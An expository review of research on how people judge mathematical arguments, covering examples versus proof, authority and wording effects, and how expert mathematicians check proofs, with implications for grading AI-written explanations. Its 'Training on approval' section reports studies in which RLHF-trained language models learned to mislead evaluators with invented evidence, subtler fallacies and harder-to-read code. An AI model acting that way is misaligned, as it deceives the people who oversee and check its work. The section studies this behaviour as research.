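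At the start of the course, 66% of the students said the numerical examples for the claim about even numbers covered only some cases. Another 32% called the argument correct but not rigorous, and 3% called it strong. By the end, 82% said the examples covered only some cases. But for a less familiar claim about numbers, the share who gave this answer fell from 71% to 61%, so the course didn't make every student more alert to the problem. Miller and colleagues had no comparison group of students who didn't take the course.

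Miller and colleagues conclude that most of the students were unconvinced by empirical arguments even before the course. But they never asked whether the students were convinced, so the survey is better evidence about what the students would accept as a proof. Almost any undergraduate is certain that two even numbers have an even sum, and can still truthfully say that a few examples cover only a few cases.

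Miller and colleagues also asked the students which argument was closest to one they would produce. At the start, 24% chose the numerical examples for the claim about even numbers, although only 3% had called that argument strong. Healy and Hoyles found the same gap in much younger pupils. By the end, 84% chose the algebraic argument.

Some readers doubt that a general argument proves a claim for every case, as they should when given only examples. Before the course, 11% of the students said that the algebraic argument for the claim about even numbers was true only for some cases, though all of them called it strong afterwards. Weber and colleagues describe similar reactions in schools. In a study by Chazan, some pupils believed that a proof in geometry applied only to the diagram next to it. Fischbein gave pupils a proof that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6. (It equals (n − 1)n(n + 1),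 and any three consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number.) Many who accepted the proof still wanted to test a large number. They may not have misunderstood the proof, since a reader who might have missed an error has some reason to check.

### Why the results differ

More than half of Martin and Harel's trainees accepted an empirical argument as a proof, but only two of Weber's 28 undergraduates did. Both groups were judging arguments rather than writing them, so the fact that people often write examples they wouldn't defend can't explain the difference.

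The more likely explanation is the sample. Zhen and colleagues see the same divide in the wider literature, where many school pupils and trainee primary teachers appear to accept examples as proof, while students who have completed courses on proof reject them. But the courses may not be the main cause, because most of Miller and colleagues' students recognised the limitation of examples before their course began. They had already passed differential and integral calculus, and students who get that far may have differed from trainee primary teachers to begin with.

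Wording probably matters too. Miller and colleagues offered "it only shows that the statement is true for some cases" as a possible answer, which is the main objection to an empirical argument. Readers who have to think of that objection themselves could miss it. Weber's undergraduates raised it themselves, so the prompt may matter little for students with their training. It could matter more for others, but none of these studies tested different wordings on comparable groups.

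Difficulty also affects the results. In the study by Knuth, Choppin and Bieda, which gave the same pupils six tasks, about a third argued from examples on one task and four-fifths did on another. A study that used only one task could therefore have reported either figure.

Readers may also find different arguments in the same text, as they do with generic examples. *What do Eighth Grade Students Look For* (Liu, 2016) gives the example of someone who writes 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 4 = 6, 2 + 6 = 8 and 4 + 6 = 10, and concludes that two even numbers always have an even sum. A reader may notice that even numbers split into pairs and that their sum does too, and so be convinced by a reason that isn't in the text. If a grader credits the writer with that reason, the result is a false acceptance.

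### How mathematicians weigh examples

Some mathematicians find examples persuasive, depending on the kind of example. Weber and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Keith Weber gave 97 mathematicians evidence that a sequence of whole numbers contains no squares. He told them that the rule for the sequence used a few basic operations, but not what the rule was.

One group saw the first 12 terms with their square roots, none of which was a whole number, and read that a computer had found no squares among the first 10,000 terms. The other group saw that terms in odd positions left remainder 2 when divided by 4 and terms in even positions left remainder 3, a pattern a computer had confirmed for 10,000 terms. Squares leave only remainder 0 or 1, so no term that fits the pattern can be a square.

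Both groups had evidence about the same 10,000 terms, but their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 16.0 for the square roots and 44.0 for the pattern. Weber had predicted this difference because most numbers aren't squares. Only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are, and squares become rarer after that, so a sequence of large numbers could easily avoid them by chance. The pattern is much less likely to occur by chance. If the remainders were random, 12 terms in a row would fit it about once in 17 million (4¹² = 16,777,216).

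In the same experiment, mathematicians found an empirical argument about remainders more persuasive than one about a rule for generating primes. This suggests that examples are more persuasive in some areas of mathematics than in others, but the two arguments also differed in other ways that could explain the result. Applied mathematicians gave somewhat higher ratings than pure mathematicians, though the difference was only marginally significant.

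Even the pattern didn't strongly persuade most of its readers. Of the 49 mathematicians who judged it, one found it completely persuasive, seven highly persuasive (as persuasive as some proofs they read), 30 somewhat persuasive and 11 not very persuasive. When Weber asked all 97 mathematicians whether a large number of examples had ever convinced them of a claim in their professional work, 26 said yes.

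Opinions varied just as widely in a study by Inglis and Mejia-Ramos. They showed 180 mathematicians an argument, based partly on numerical evidence, that the decimal digits of π include a million 7s in a row. Five rated it 100% persuasive and 23 rated it 0%.

Weber and colleagues use these results to challenge the view that mathematicians become certain only through deduction. One objection is that mathematicians keep looking for proofs of claims that have passed enormous numbers of tests, which seems to show that the tests didn't convince them. Weber and colleagues answer with the philosopher Alexander Paseau's comparison to a marathon runner, who could reach the finish by car but wants to run there. Similarly, a mathematician may already believe a claim and still want a proof, because it would explain why the claim is true or because proving things is what mathematicians do.

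Their main example is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When they wrote, computers had checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Larger even numbers also tend to have more such sums. The number 10 has only two (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), but every tested even number above 100,000 has more than 500. A counterexample would have none, so if one existed, it would probably be small, and the checks would have found it. Many mathematicians regard the conjecture as true for reasons like these, although the philosopher Hilary Putnam didn't find the evidence compelling.

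Weber and colleagues don't think a long list of checks is always good evidence. Teachers often warn pupils against relying on examples by citing the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a square, which first fails when n is above 10²⁵. But this is another case where numbers merely lack a rare property. Near a large number N, about one number in 2√N is a square, so the chance that 1141n² + 1 is a square is roughly 1 in 68n. Adding these chances from n = 1 to 10²⁵ gives about 0.9, so we would expect fewer than one square in all those cases even if squares turned up at random. The checks are therefore very weak evidence for the claim.

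Evidence that numbers *share* a fairly uncommon property can also mislead. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for each of the forty whole numbers from n = 0 to n = 39, then fails at n = 40. The largest of those primes is 1601, and fewer than one in six of the numbers up to 1601 are prime. A surprising pattern suggests there is a reason for it, but that reason may apply only to the cases that have been checked.

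### What to ask graders of AI-written text

Weber and colleagues recommend teaching students that examples aren't a proof, and also when examples are good evidence. Graders need to make the same distinction. If they answer only the question "How convincing is this explanation?", a mathematician may give a high score because the examples are strong evidence, and another grader may give the same score because they think the examples are a proof. A third may give a low score to a sound proof because they already knew the claim was true, so the proof didn't make them more confident.

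It would be clearer to ask graders separately how sure they are that the claim is true and whether the argument proves it for every case. For GPT-4.1's comparison of the two expressions, a careful grader could answer "fairly sure" to the first question and "no" to the second. Asking which cases or steps are missing would also help identify graders who reject every argument that contains examples, because they would have nothing to name when the examples cover every case.

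Ranking arguments cannot replace these questions. Liu gave eight pupils aged about 14 five claims, each with four arguments, and asked them to rank each claim's arguments from most to least convincing. One claim was false, so none of its arguments could be sound, but the pupils still had to rank one of them first. Similarly, a grader asked to pick the better of two AI-written explanations has to choose one even if both are unsound.

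These studies suggest that graders with university training in proof would probably refuse to call an AI-written explanation a proof if it consisted only of examples, while many with less training might accept it. But people wrote all the arguments in these experiments, and the empirical ones were often little more than short lists of cases. AI-written solutions can be much longer and can mix sample values with correct algebra and real theorems. A grader who rejects four sums offered as a proof might not notice that one step of a page-long solution rests on four similar checks. Knowing that an AI system wrote the text could also make graders more suspicious or more trusting, and these experiments can't show which.

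The source of the examples matters too. The mathematicians in Weber's study had little reason to doubt that a computer had checked 10,000 terms. If the same claim appears in an AI-written explanation, the grader first has to find out whether anyone ran the check.

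## What makes an unsound explanation convincing

Readers who can't tell whether an argument is sound may judge it by things that have little to do with the reasoning, such as the author's reputation or the length of the text. Researchers have used real mathematical arguments to test the effects of including a famous author's name and of describing a picture in words. The best evidence on length and confident wording comes from people judging AI answers to factual questions, so it may not carry over to proofs.

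### A famous name

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates to read three arguments online and rate how far each one persuaded them, from 0 to 100. A random half saw who had written the argument. One of the arguments was that π contains a million 7s in a row, and mathematicians' ratings of it ranged from 0 to 100.

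Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had given the argument about π in a talk. The second argument was a picture that J. E. Littlewood had printed as "the only proof needed" that, if you repeatedly apply an increasing function, the results settle towards a number that the function leaves unchanged. The third was a textbook's proof by induction that the nth prime is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos then ran two more experiments with mathematicians only. In the first, with 71 people, they replaced the induction proof with a harder proof by George Pólya. In the second, with 214 people, they went back to the original arguments but reworded the question. These are the average ratings without and with the author's name:

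| Readers | Argument about π | Littlewood's picture | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 mathematicians | 35.8 → 45.9 | 36.1 → 53.4 | 82.2 → 80.3 |
| 194 students | 46.1 → 50.8 | 40.8 → 34.3 | 74.1 → 75.0 |
| 71 mathematicians | 27.8 → 40.0 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 78.7 → 78.7 (Pólya) |
| 214 mathematicians | 24.2 → 35.8 | 36.2 → 47.6 | 90.4 → 83.9 |

Among mathematicians, Gowers's name raised ratings of the argument about π by 10 to 12 points and of the picture by 11 to 24 points. It made no significant difference to ratings of either proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos conclude that the name swayed students too, but the students' ratings rose by less than 5 points, which could easily be chance.

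Littlewood's name didn't raise the students' ratings of the picture, and their comments suggest why. Of the 36 students who explained their rating, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin". Only two of the 35 mathematicians who commented made this objection. Twelve of the mathematicians, but none of the students, discussed how easily they could turn the picture into a proof.

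Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain these results with a simple model. A reader first judges the argument itself, and the author's name matters only if the reader is still uncertain. The proofs left little doubt, so the name made little difference. The same was true for the many students who were sure that a picture doesn't count. The mathematicians were less sure about the picture, and the name made the largest difference for them. One of them reasoned that a reputable author would presumably mention any evidence against the claim.

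That is a sensible reason to believe a claim, but not a reason to think that the argument proves it. The reworded question in the last experiment was meant to separate these judgments by asking how far readers were persuaded that the claim was true "given the information, and only the information" in the argument. The name still raised the ratings of both informal arguments by more than 11 points.

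The model fits the results, but Inglis and Mejia-Ramos devised it after seeing most of them, and they never measured uncertainty separately. Both proofs were also sound. A famous name might lead readers to accept a flawed proof if they haven't found the flaw, and the model predicts this for proofs that are very difficult or that readers must judge quickly. Something similar may happen in research. When mathematicians were checking Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, one argued that it "must be right", partly because his earlier work had been reliable.

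None of these experiments named an AI system as the author. If the model is right, an AI system's reputation would affect graders most when they can't follow its proof. Hiding which system wrote a proof, as Nader and colleagues did for their human markers, removes this influence. Graders may still trust a false lemma, though, if the system calls it a well-known theorem.

### A picture described in words

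Readers may also find a picture more convincing when it comes with a description. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos tested this with Young's inequality, which applies to any continuous curve that starts at 0 and always rises. For any nonnegative numbers a and b, the area under the curve from 0 to a, plus the area between the curve and the vertical axis from 0 up to b, is at least ab. For the line y = x, the two regions are triangles with areas a²/2 and b²/2, and their sum minus ab is (a − b)²/2, which is never negative.

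The readers were 56 research mathematicians and 58 undergraduates. Some saw only two images of the areas, while others also read a short passage that matched each area to its part of the formula and pointed out that the areas together are at least as large as the rectangle with sides a and b. Everyone then chose one of five verdicts, from "definitely true" to "this gives no useful information about the claim".

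Among the mathematicians, 19 out of 28 chose "definitely true" with the description and 9 out of 28 without it. Among the students, 13 out of 34 chose it with the description and 2 out of 24 without.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos repeated the experiment with 24 mathematicians and 39 students to test whether the description had only helped people find the relevant parts of the image. This time, the version without a description had arrows pointing to those parts. Readers of the description were still more likely to call the evidence definitive.

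Inglis and Mejía-Ramos treat the passage as mere description that offers no deductive support. This is debatable, because the passage also explains why one curve can represent both functions in the formula, which would inform a reader who had missed it. Young's inequality is also true, and the picture contains the main idea of a proof, so the extra confidence didn't lead anyone to a false conclusion. Still, the passage includes the crucial comparison of areas without any argument for it. An AI-written explanation that restates a pattern in full sentences could gain credibility in the same way.

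### Familiar terms and technical notation

The evidence on fluent writing and notation is less direct. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos describe two relevant studies. In a 2003 study by Annie and John Selden, undergraduates did no better than chance at telling a correct proof from flawed arguments that looked like proofs. The students tended to accept arguments they could easily understand, whether or not these proved the claim, but their judgements improved considerably when the interviewer encouraged them to reflect. In a 2002 study by Eric Knuth, secondary school teachers gave some of their highest ratings to arguments whose terms and methods they already knew.

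A reader can understand every sentence of an explanation without knowing why the conclusion follows, as the sham proof about horses shows. A language model can write smoothly whether or not its argument is sound, so a grader can infer very little about soundness from how easy the text is to read.

Symbols might impress readers because they look rigorous even to someone who can't follow them. Harel and Sowder found that some university students were convinced by the form of an argument, or by manipulating symbols without thinking about what they meant. This would also fit Martin and Harel's finding that many trainee teachers accepted an incorrect deductive argument. But such studies compare different arguments. To isolate the effect of notation, researchers would have to give readers the same flawed argument with and without symbols.

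### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers written by AI models were correct. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

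Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. They measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if a participant gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a participant who rated every answer ten points too high would have the same AUC.

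Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.589 for GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM 2 and 0.592 for GPT-4o. The models' confidence had AUCs of 0.751, 0.746 and 0.781. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. These models are old, and the figures don't describe current systems. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which may have made that confidence more informative than it would be on an ordinary set of questions.

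Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations shown to 179 of the participants. The model's answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Typical lengths for GPT-3.5 were 115 words for a long explanation and 34 for a short one. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The evidence for both effects was strong. For example, the difference in estimates between long and short explanations was 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it didn't, though this ratio doesn't measure the size of the effect.

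The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. But when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people told right from wrong answers better. They still didn't choose better answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions, because they knew too little about the subjects.

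People also respond to confident wording when there is no explanation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant did half the task in English and half in their other language. They saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer.

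When the opening of an answer to a geography question expressed strong certainty, people relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Models often use such wording when they are wrong. On a separate set of exam questions, 11% to 16% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in these four languages were wrong. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in 7% to 12% of cases where the wording is strong. This assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and that they would rely on answers to exam questions as often as on answers to geography questions.

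GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. People tended to rely more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on expressions of strong certainty. Mathematicians normally write proofs in plain statements, so a grader could take the ordinary style of a proof as a sign of confidence.

It is unclear how far this applies to proofs. A proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to check it, unlike an AI's answer to a factual question such as the capital of Kiribati. Length can also be a good sign in a proof, since covering every case takes space. If the authority model extends to other cues, length and wording should most influence graders who can't follow the steps.

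### Training on approval

AI developers can make these problems worse unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model to get higher scores from the second. An answer with a hidden error can score as well as a correct one.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve all its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 50% + 20% = 70%. If it learns to answer 60% of the questions correctly, its approval rate rises to 60% + 16% = 76%. If it is still right only half the time but its errors become harder to spot, so that raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, its approval rate rises to 50% + 30% = 80%. Training on approval alone would favour making errors harder to spot over this gain in accuracy.

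*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The question-answering model was trained in two ways, once on ratings of arguments from a similar task and once on general preferences between chatbot answers.

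Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but approval rose. So did false acceptances, which Wen and colleagues counted on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False acceptances before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on argument ratings | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
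| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were no less diligent with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on its programs. But the model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, fewer contradictions and subtler causal fallacies. Such fallacies may be hard to notice because a plausible mechanism is persuasive in itself.

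The programming result is the most relevant to general claims, because a program is correct only if it works for every permitted input. An evaluator who approves one after a few tests is relying on an empirical argument. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues used passing the two easiest tests for each problem as a proxy for human approval and rewarded the model for it. After this training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on following the logic.

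Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training set-up inflated these effects. In the question-answering task, the software cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

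Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on chatbot preferences with a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result. In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team defend the set-up as realistic, pointing out that shortened inputs are common in training software and that human raters often have no time to check a long source.

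Even if the critique is right, the evaluators accepted many wrong answers that they had the means to check. But the critique makes it less certain how often ordinary training produces such answers. The human results are best read as a warning from 2024 about small models trained under poor conditions, not as an estimate for current systems.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different measure. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. An explanation could mislead in this way if it is correct about every case it mentions but implies more than those cases show.

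When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. For mathematical explanations, though, rewarding only the correct final answer would favour a lucky guess from sample values as much as a proof. Developers would also have to grade the reasoning or train models to write solutions that people can check.

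## What expertise changes

Mathematicians are better graders than students, at least for short proofs that contain a definite error. This fits the idea that a famous name or a confident tone mainly sways readers who can't settle a question themselves. But when a proof only leaves something out, mathematicians often disagree with each other.

### Clear errors

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments on an eye-tracking screen. The students had all taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra. Arguments 1 to 4, which come from Annie and John Selden's 2003 study of undergraduates, are presented as proofs that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n.

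| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calls (3n + 1)² a multiple of 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Shows that n² is not a multiple of 3 if n is not | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Goes from n × n = 3x straight to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Assumes at the start that n is a multiple of 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 5. Finds the integral of 1/x by taking a limit | 6 | 11 |
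| 6. Relies on a false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |

Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians always rejected them, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54 verdicts. The two groups accepted the other three arguments at similar rates, the mathematicians in half of their verdicts and the students in 26 of 54, so the mathematicians weren't stricter in general. Clear mistakes made no real difference to how often the students accepted an argument. The groups' total reading times didn't differ significantly, so extra time probably doesn't explain the mathematicians' success.

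Argument 6 most closely resembles the false lemmas that AI systems write. It is meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The author supposes that there are only finitely many, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1, and none of the listed primes divides it. The author then claims that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would have to be a prime missing from the list.

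The theorem is true and the rest of the logic is sound, but the claim about prime factors is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, and its only prime factor is 3. The construction can produce this counterexample, because if 5 were the only prime on the list, the new number would be 5 + 4 = 9. Eight of the 18 students accepted the proof.

A student can reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier study by Weber and Alcock of 13 undergraduates. Six of them rejected a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting correct verdicts would have overstated the students' ability to check proofs.

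### Where readers look

People mostly look at what they are thinking about, so eye movements give a rough record of attention, though not of the reasons for it. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent a similar total time on formulas (370 seconds for the students and 349 for the mathematicians), but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which normally explain how the steps fit together. The false claim in Argument 6 is a sentence with no algebra, so a reader who concentrates on the algebra could easily pass over it.

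The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason one line follows from another, which researchers call a *warrant*.

A reader who never asks why a step is valid can't tell it from an invalid step of the same form. In Argument 3, for example, the step from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" is valid because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. With 4 in place of 3, the step would be invalid, since 4 divides 6 × 6 = 36 but doesn't divide 6.

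To test their interpretation, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers of Argument 6 went from a line to the previous one and back. Some lines need a reason that connects them to the line before, while others only introduce a definition or start a new point. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these movements where a reason was needed than where one wasn't, and the students made 5.0 more.

This fits the idea that mathematicians search harder for warrants, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Six of the eight line-to-line steps need a reason. If the figures are totals, as seems likely from their size, a reader who looked back equally often at every step would still show a difference between the steps that need a reason and those that don't, and the difference would be larger for a reader who looked back more.

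Mathematicians' own accounts of how they read may be unreliable. Some mathematicians Weber interviewed said that they first read a proof for the general idea and then return to the details. But in the eye-tracking experiment, mathematicians had used half of their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One of them said that she normally scanned a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so. In *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) also found no evidence of skimming when mathematicians read research papers. Anyone who trains graders should therefore be careful about teaching them to copy what experts say they do.

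Weber's direct observations are more useful. Seven of his eight mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they had and what it assumed, which a reader can often do from the first line or two. One saw that Argument 1 starts with odd values of n² and looked ahead for the even ones to check that the proof covered every case. Another rejected Argument 4 as soon as he saw that it assumed its own conclusion.

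Asking people to check a proof may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked experts and novices to judge whether one proof was valid and to understand another. They found negligible differences in how people read for the two tasks.

### Testing a doubtful step

Experts use examples when they check a proof. Weber asked his eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory, a field none of them researched. They read the Seldens' four arguments and then up to four harder ones, of the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal.

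In 77 cases a mathematician was unsure about a step but then found grounds to accept it. In 48 of these the grounds were properties of the numbers involved, and 15 times the mathematician more or less proved the step. In 19 cases the mathematician relied only on examples. (The other ten didn't fit either group.)

Seven of the 19 used a generic example, meaning they started with one example and found a general reason in it. One mathematician was checking a proof step where n isn't a perfect square and you add up all its factors by taking each factor d below √n together with its partner n/d. He tried 8, whose factors pair off as 1 and 8, and 2 and 4, for a total of 15. He noticed that when two different factors multiply to 8, one must be below √8 and the other above it. The proof also assumed that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, which 8 doesn't, but his reason doesn't depend on that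 assumption.

In six cases the mathematician looked for a counterexample and accepted the step after failing to find one. One of these steps claimed that every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (including 2⁰ = 1). The mathematician tried the kinds of numbers he thought might cause trouble, starting with powers of 2, then odd numbers, and then 6, which is neither. He could also have proved the claim by noting that repeatedly halving a positive whole number must eventually give an odd one.

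In the remaining six cases, the mathematicians checked less thoroughly. In four, a mathematician spotted a pattern in a few systematically chosen numbers, and in the other two, the mathematician relied on a single example. In one of those two, the claim was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, and the mathematician checked only a = 2, which gives 10.

Weber's mathematicians were reading deductive arguments, and they had usually checked an argument's structure before they used examples to decide whether to trust a single step. Sometimes the example also showed them why the step was true. Using examples this way is different from accepting an empirical argument as a proof.

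In 12 of the 19 cases, though, they accepted a general statement because it held for the numbers they had tried. Checking examples can't prove a general step in a proof, just as it can't prove the theorem itself. It is reasonably safe when a false statement would fail early. The false claim in Argument 6 holds for 5 but fails for 9, the next number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. A step claiming that n² + n + 41 is always prime would be much harder to catch this way, because it holds for every n from 0 to 39.

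The mathematicians may also have assumed that the author had a reason for each doubtful step. Of the 77 doubtful steps, 71 came from the harder arguments, which the mathematicians read as possible journal submissions. That assumption is fairly reasonable when a mathematician submits a proof, but it is riskier with AI-written text because language models sometimes invent or misstate theorems.

### What an author may leave out

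All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw that the theorem about primes would fill the gap in Argument 3, but they struggled to decide whether the student had to mention it. A student could perhaps use the theorem without comment if the course had already covered it, but otherwise the student had left out the only difficult part of the proof. One mathematician pointed out that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the theorem. Five of the eight eventually rejected the argument, all with some reservations.

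Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians rejected Argument 2, which the Seldens considered a genuine proof. One of them judged it invalid because of its presentation, complaining that the student had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order or explained what they were doing.

The mathematicians split six to six on Argument 5. The usual formula for the integral of xᵏ divides by k + 1, so it is undefined at k = −1. The author rewrites the formula as (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, shows that this approaches ln x plus a constant as k approaches −1, and concludes that this is the integral of 1/x. But the author never justifies the assumption that the integral of xᵏ approaches the integral of 1/x. One mathematician objected that the author doesn't say how the exponential function and the logarithm are defined. Another thought the argument was probably valid, but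 with "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

A few careless readings could explain these disagreements among only 12 mathematicians. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) therefore asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. They too disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

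Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a grader who rejects a proof can point to a particular fault, while a grader who accepts one has to rely on not having found any. If so, a confident rejection deserves more weight than a confident acceptance, but graders would still need to name the fault so others can check it.

Inglis and colleagues also showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most didn't change their verdict. If they had merely overlooked the problem, we would expect more of them to change it. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

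The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto disputed a stronger version of this conclusion, arguing in *Mathematical proof* (2016) that the data don't rule out an objective standard of proof. He still considered the study valuable because he thought it exposed a major weakness in the position of Jodi Azzouni, one of the philosophers who had claimed that mathematicians agree about which proofs are valid.

Disagreement alone can't settle whether an objective standard exists, since experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. The results of Inglis and colleagues could also arise if mathematicians share a standard of proof but differ over which details an author may leave to the reader. Those results are still a problem for anyone who treats one mathematician's verdict as correct, because another could see the same gap and consider it acceptable.

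How much mathematicians agree also depends on the kind of argument they are judging. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid.

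The mathematicians regarded the visual and computer-assisted arguments as atypical. They knew that many colleagues might judge these arguments differently, and said their own judgment depended on context. So they often know when their judgment rests on a convention, and could say so if asked.

These studies are compatible, because mathematicians can strongly agree about typical proofs and still disagree about a proof with a debatable gap. For AI-written proofs, this suggests that mathematicians would mostly agree about a complete proof that uses standard methods, but would probably agree less about a page of correct algebra with an unexplained step.

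### Agreement about which proof explains best

Mathematicians can agree very closely when asked which of two proofs better explains why a statement is true. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians in Auckland and at Rutgers to make 20 such choices each. The nine proofs all dealt with the same statement, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4.

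Mejía Ramos and colleagues gave each proof the score that best fit all the mathematicians' choices. To measure agreement, they repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random groups and compared the scores calculated from each group's choices. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores from pure and applied mathematicians were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.957, although the applied mathematicians agreed somewhat less among themselves.

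This doesn't mean that the mathematicians would have agreed so closely about validity. Two of the proofs use the same algebra. Both rearrange the equation to x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, split 9x into 5x and 4x, and factorise. One is a short narrative and the other sets out the steps in two columns with much more detail. If one is valid, so is the other, yet the narrative came top with a score of 1.52 and the two-column version scored −0.18. In the statistical model behind the scores, the chance that someone prefers the narrative is

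e^1.52 / (e^1.52 + e^(−0.18)) ≈ 0.85.

The model predicts that mathematicians would choose the narrative version about 85% of the time, even though both versions prove the same result with the same argument.

A one-line proof came second. It states only how the equation factorises, so readers have to multiply out (x − 1)²(x − 4) themselves to check it. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version made it harder for mathematically trained readers to understand, and suggest that some gaps could make a proof more explanatory. If they are right, a grader who rewards good explanations might prefer the version that leaves more steps unchecked.

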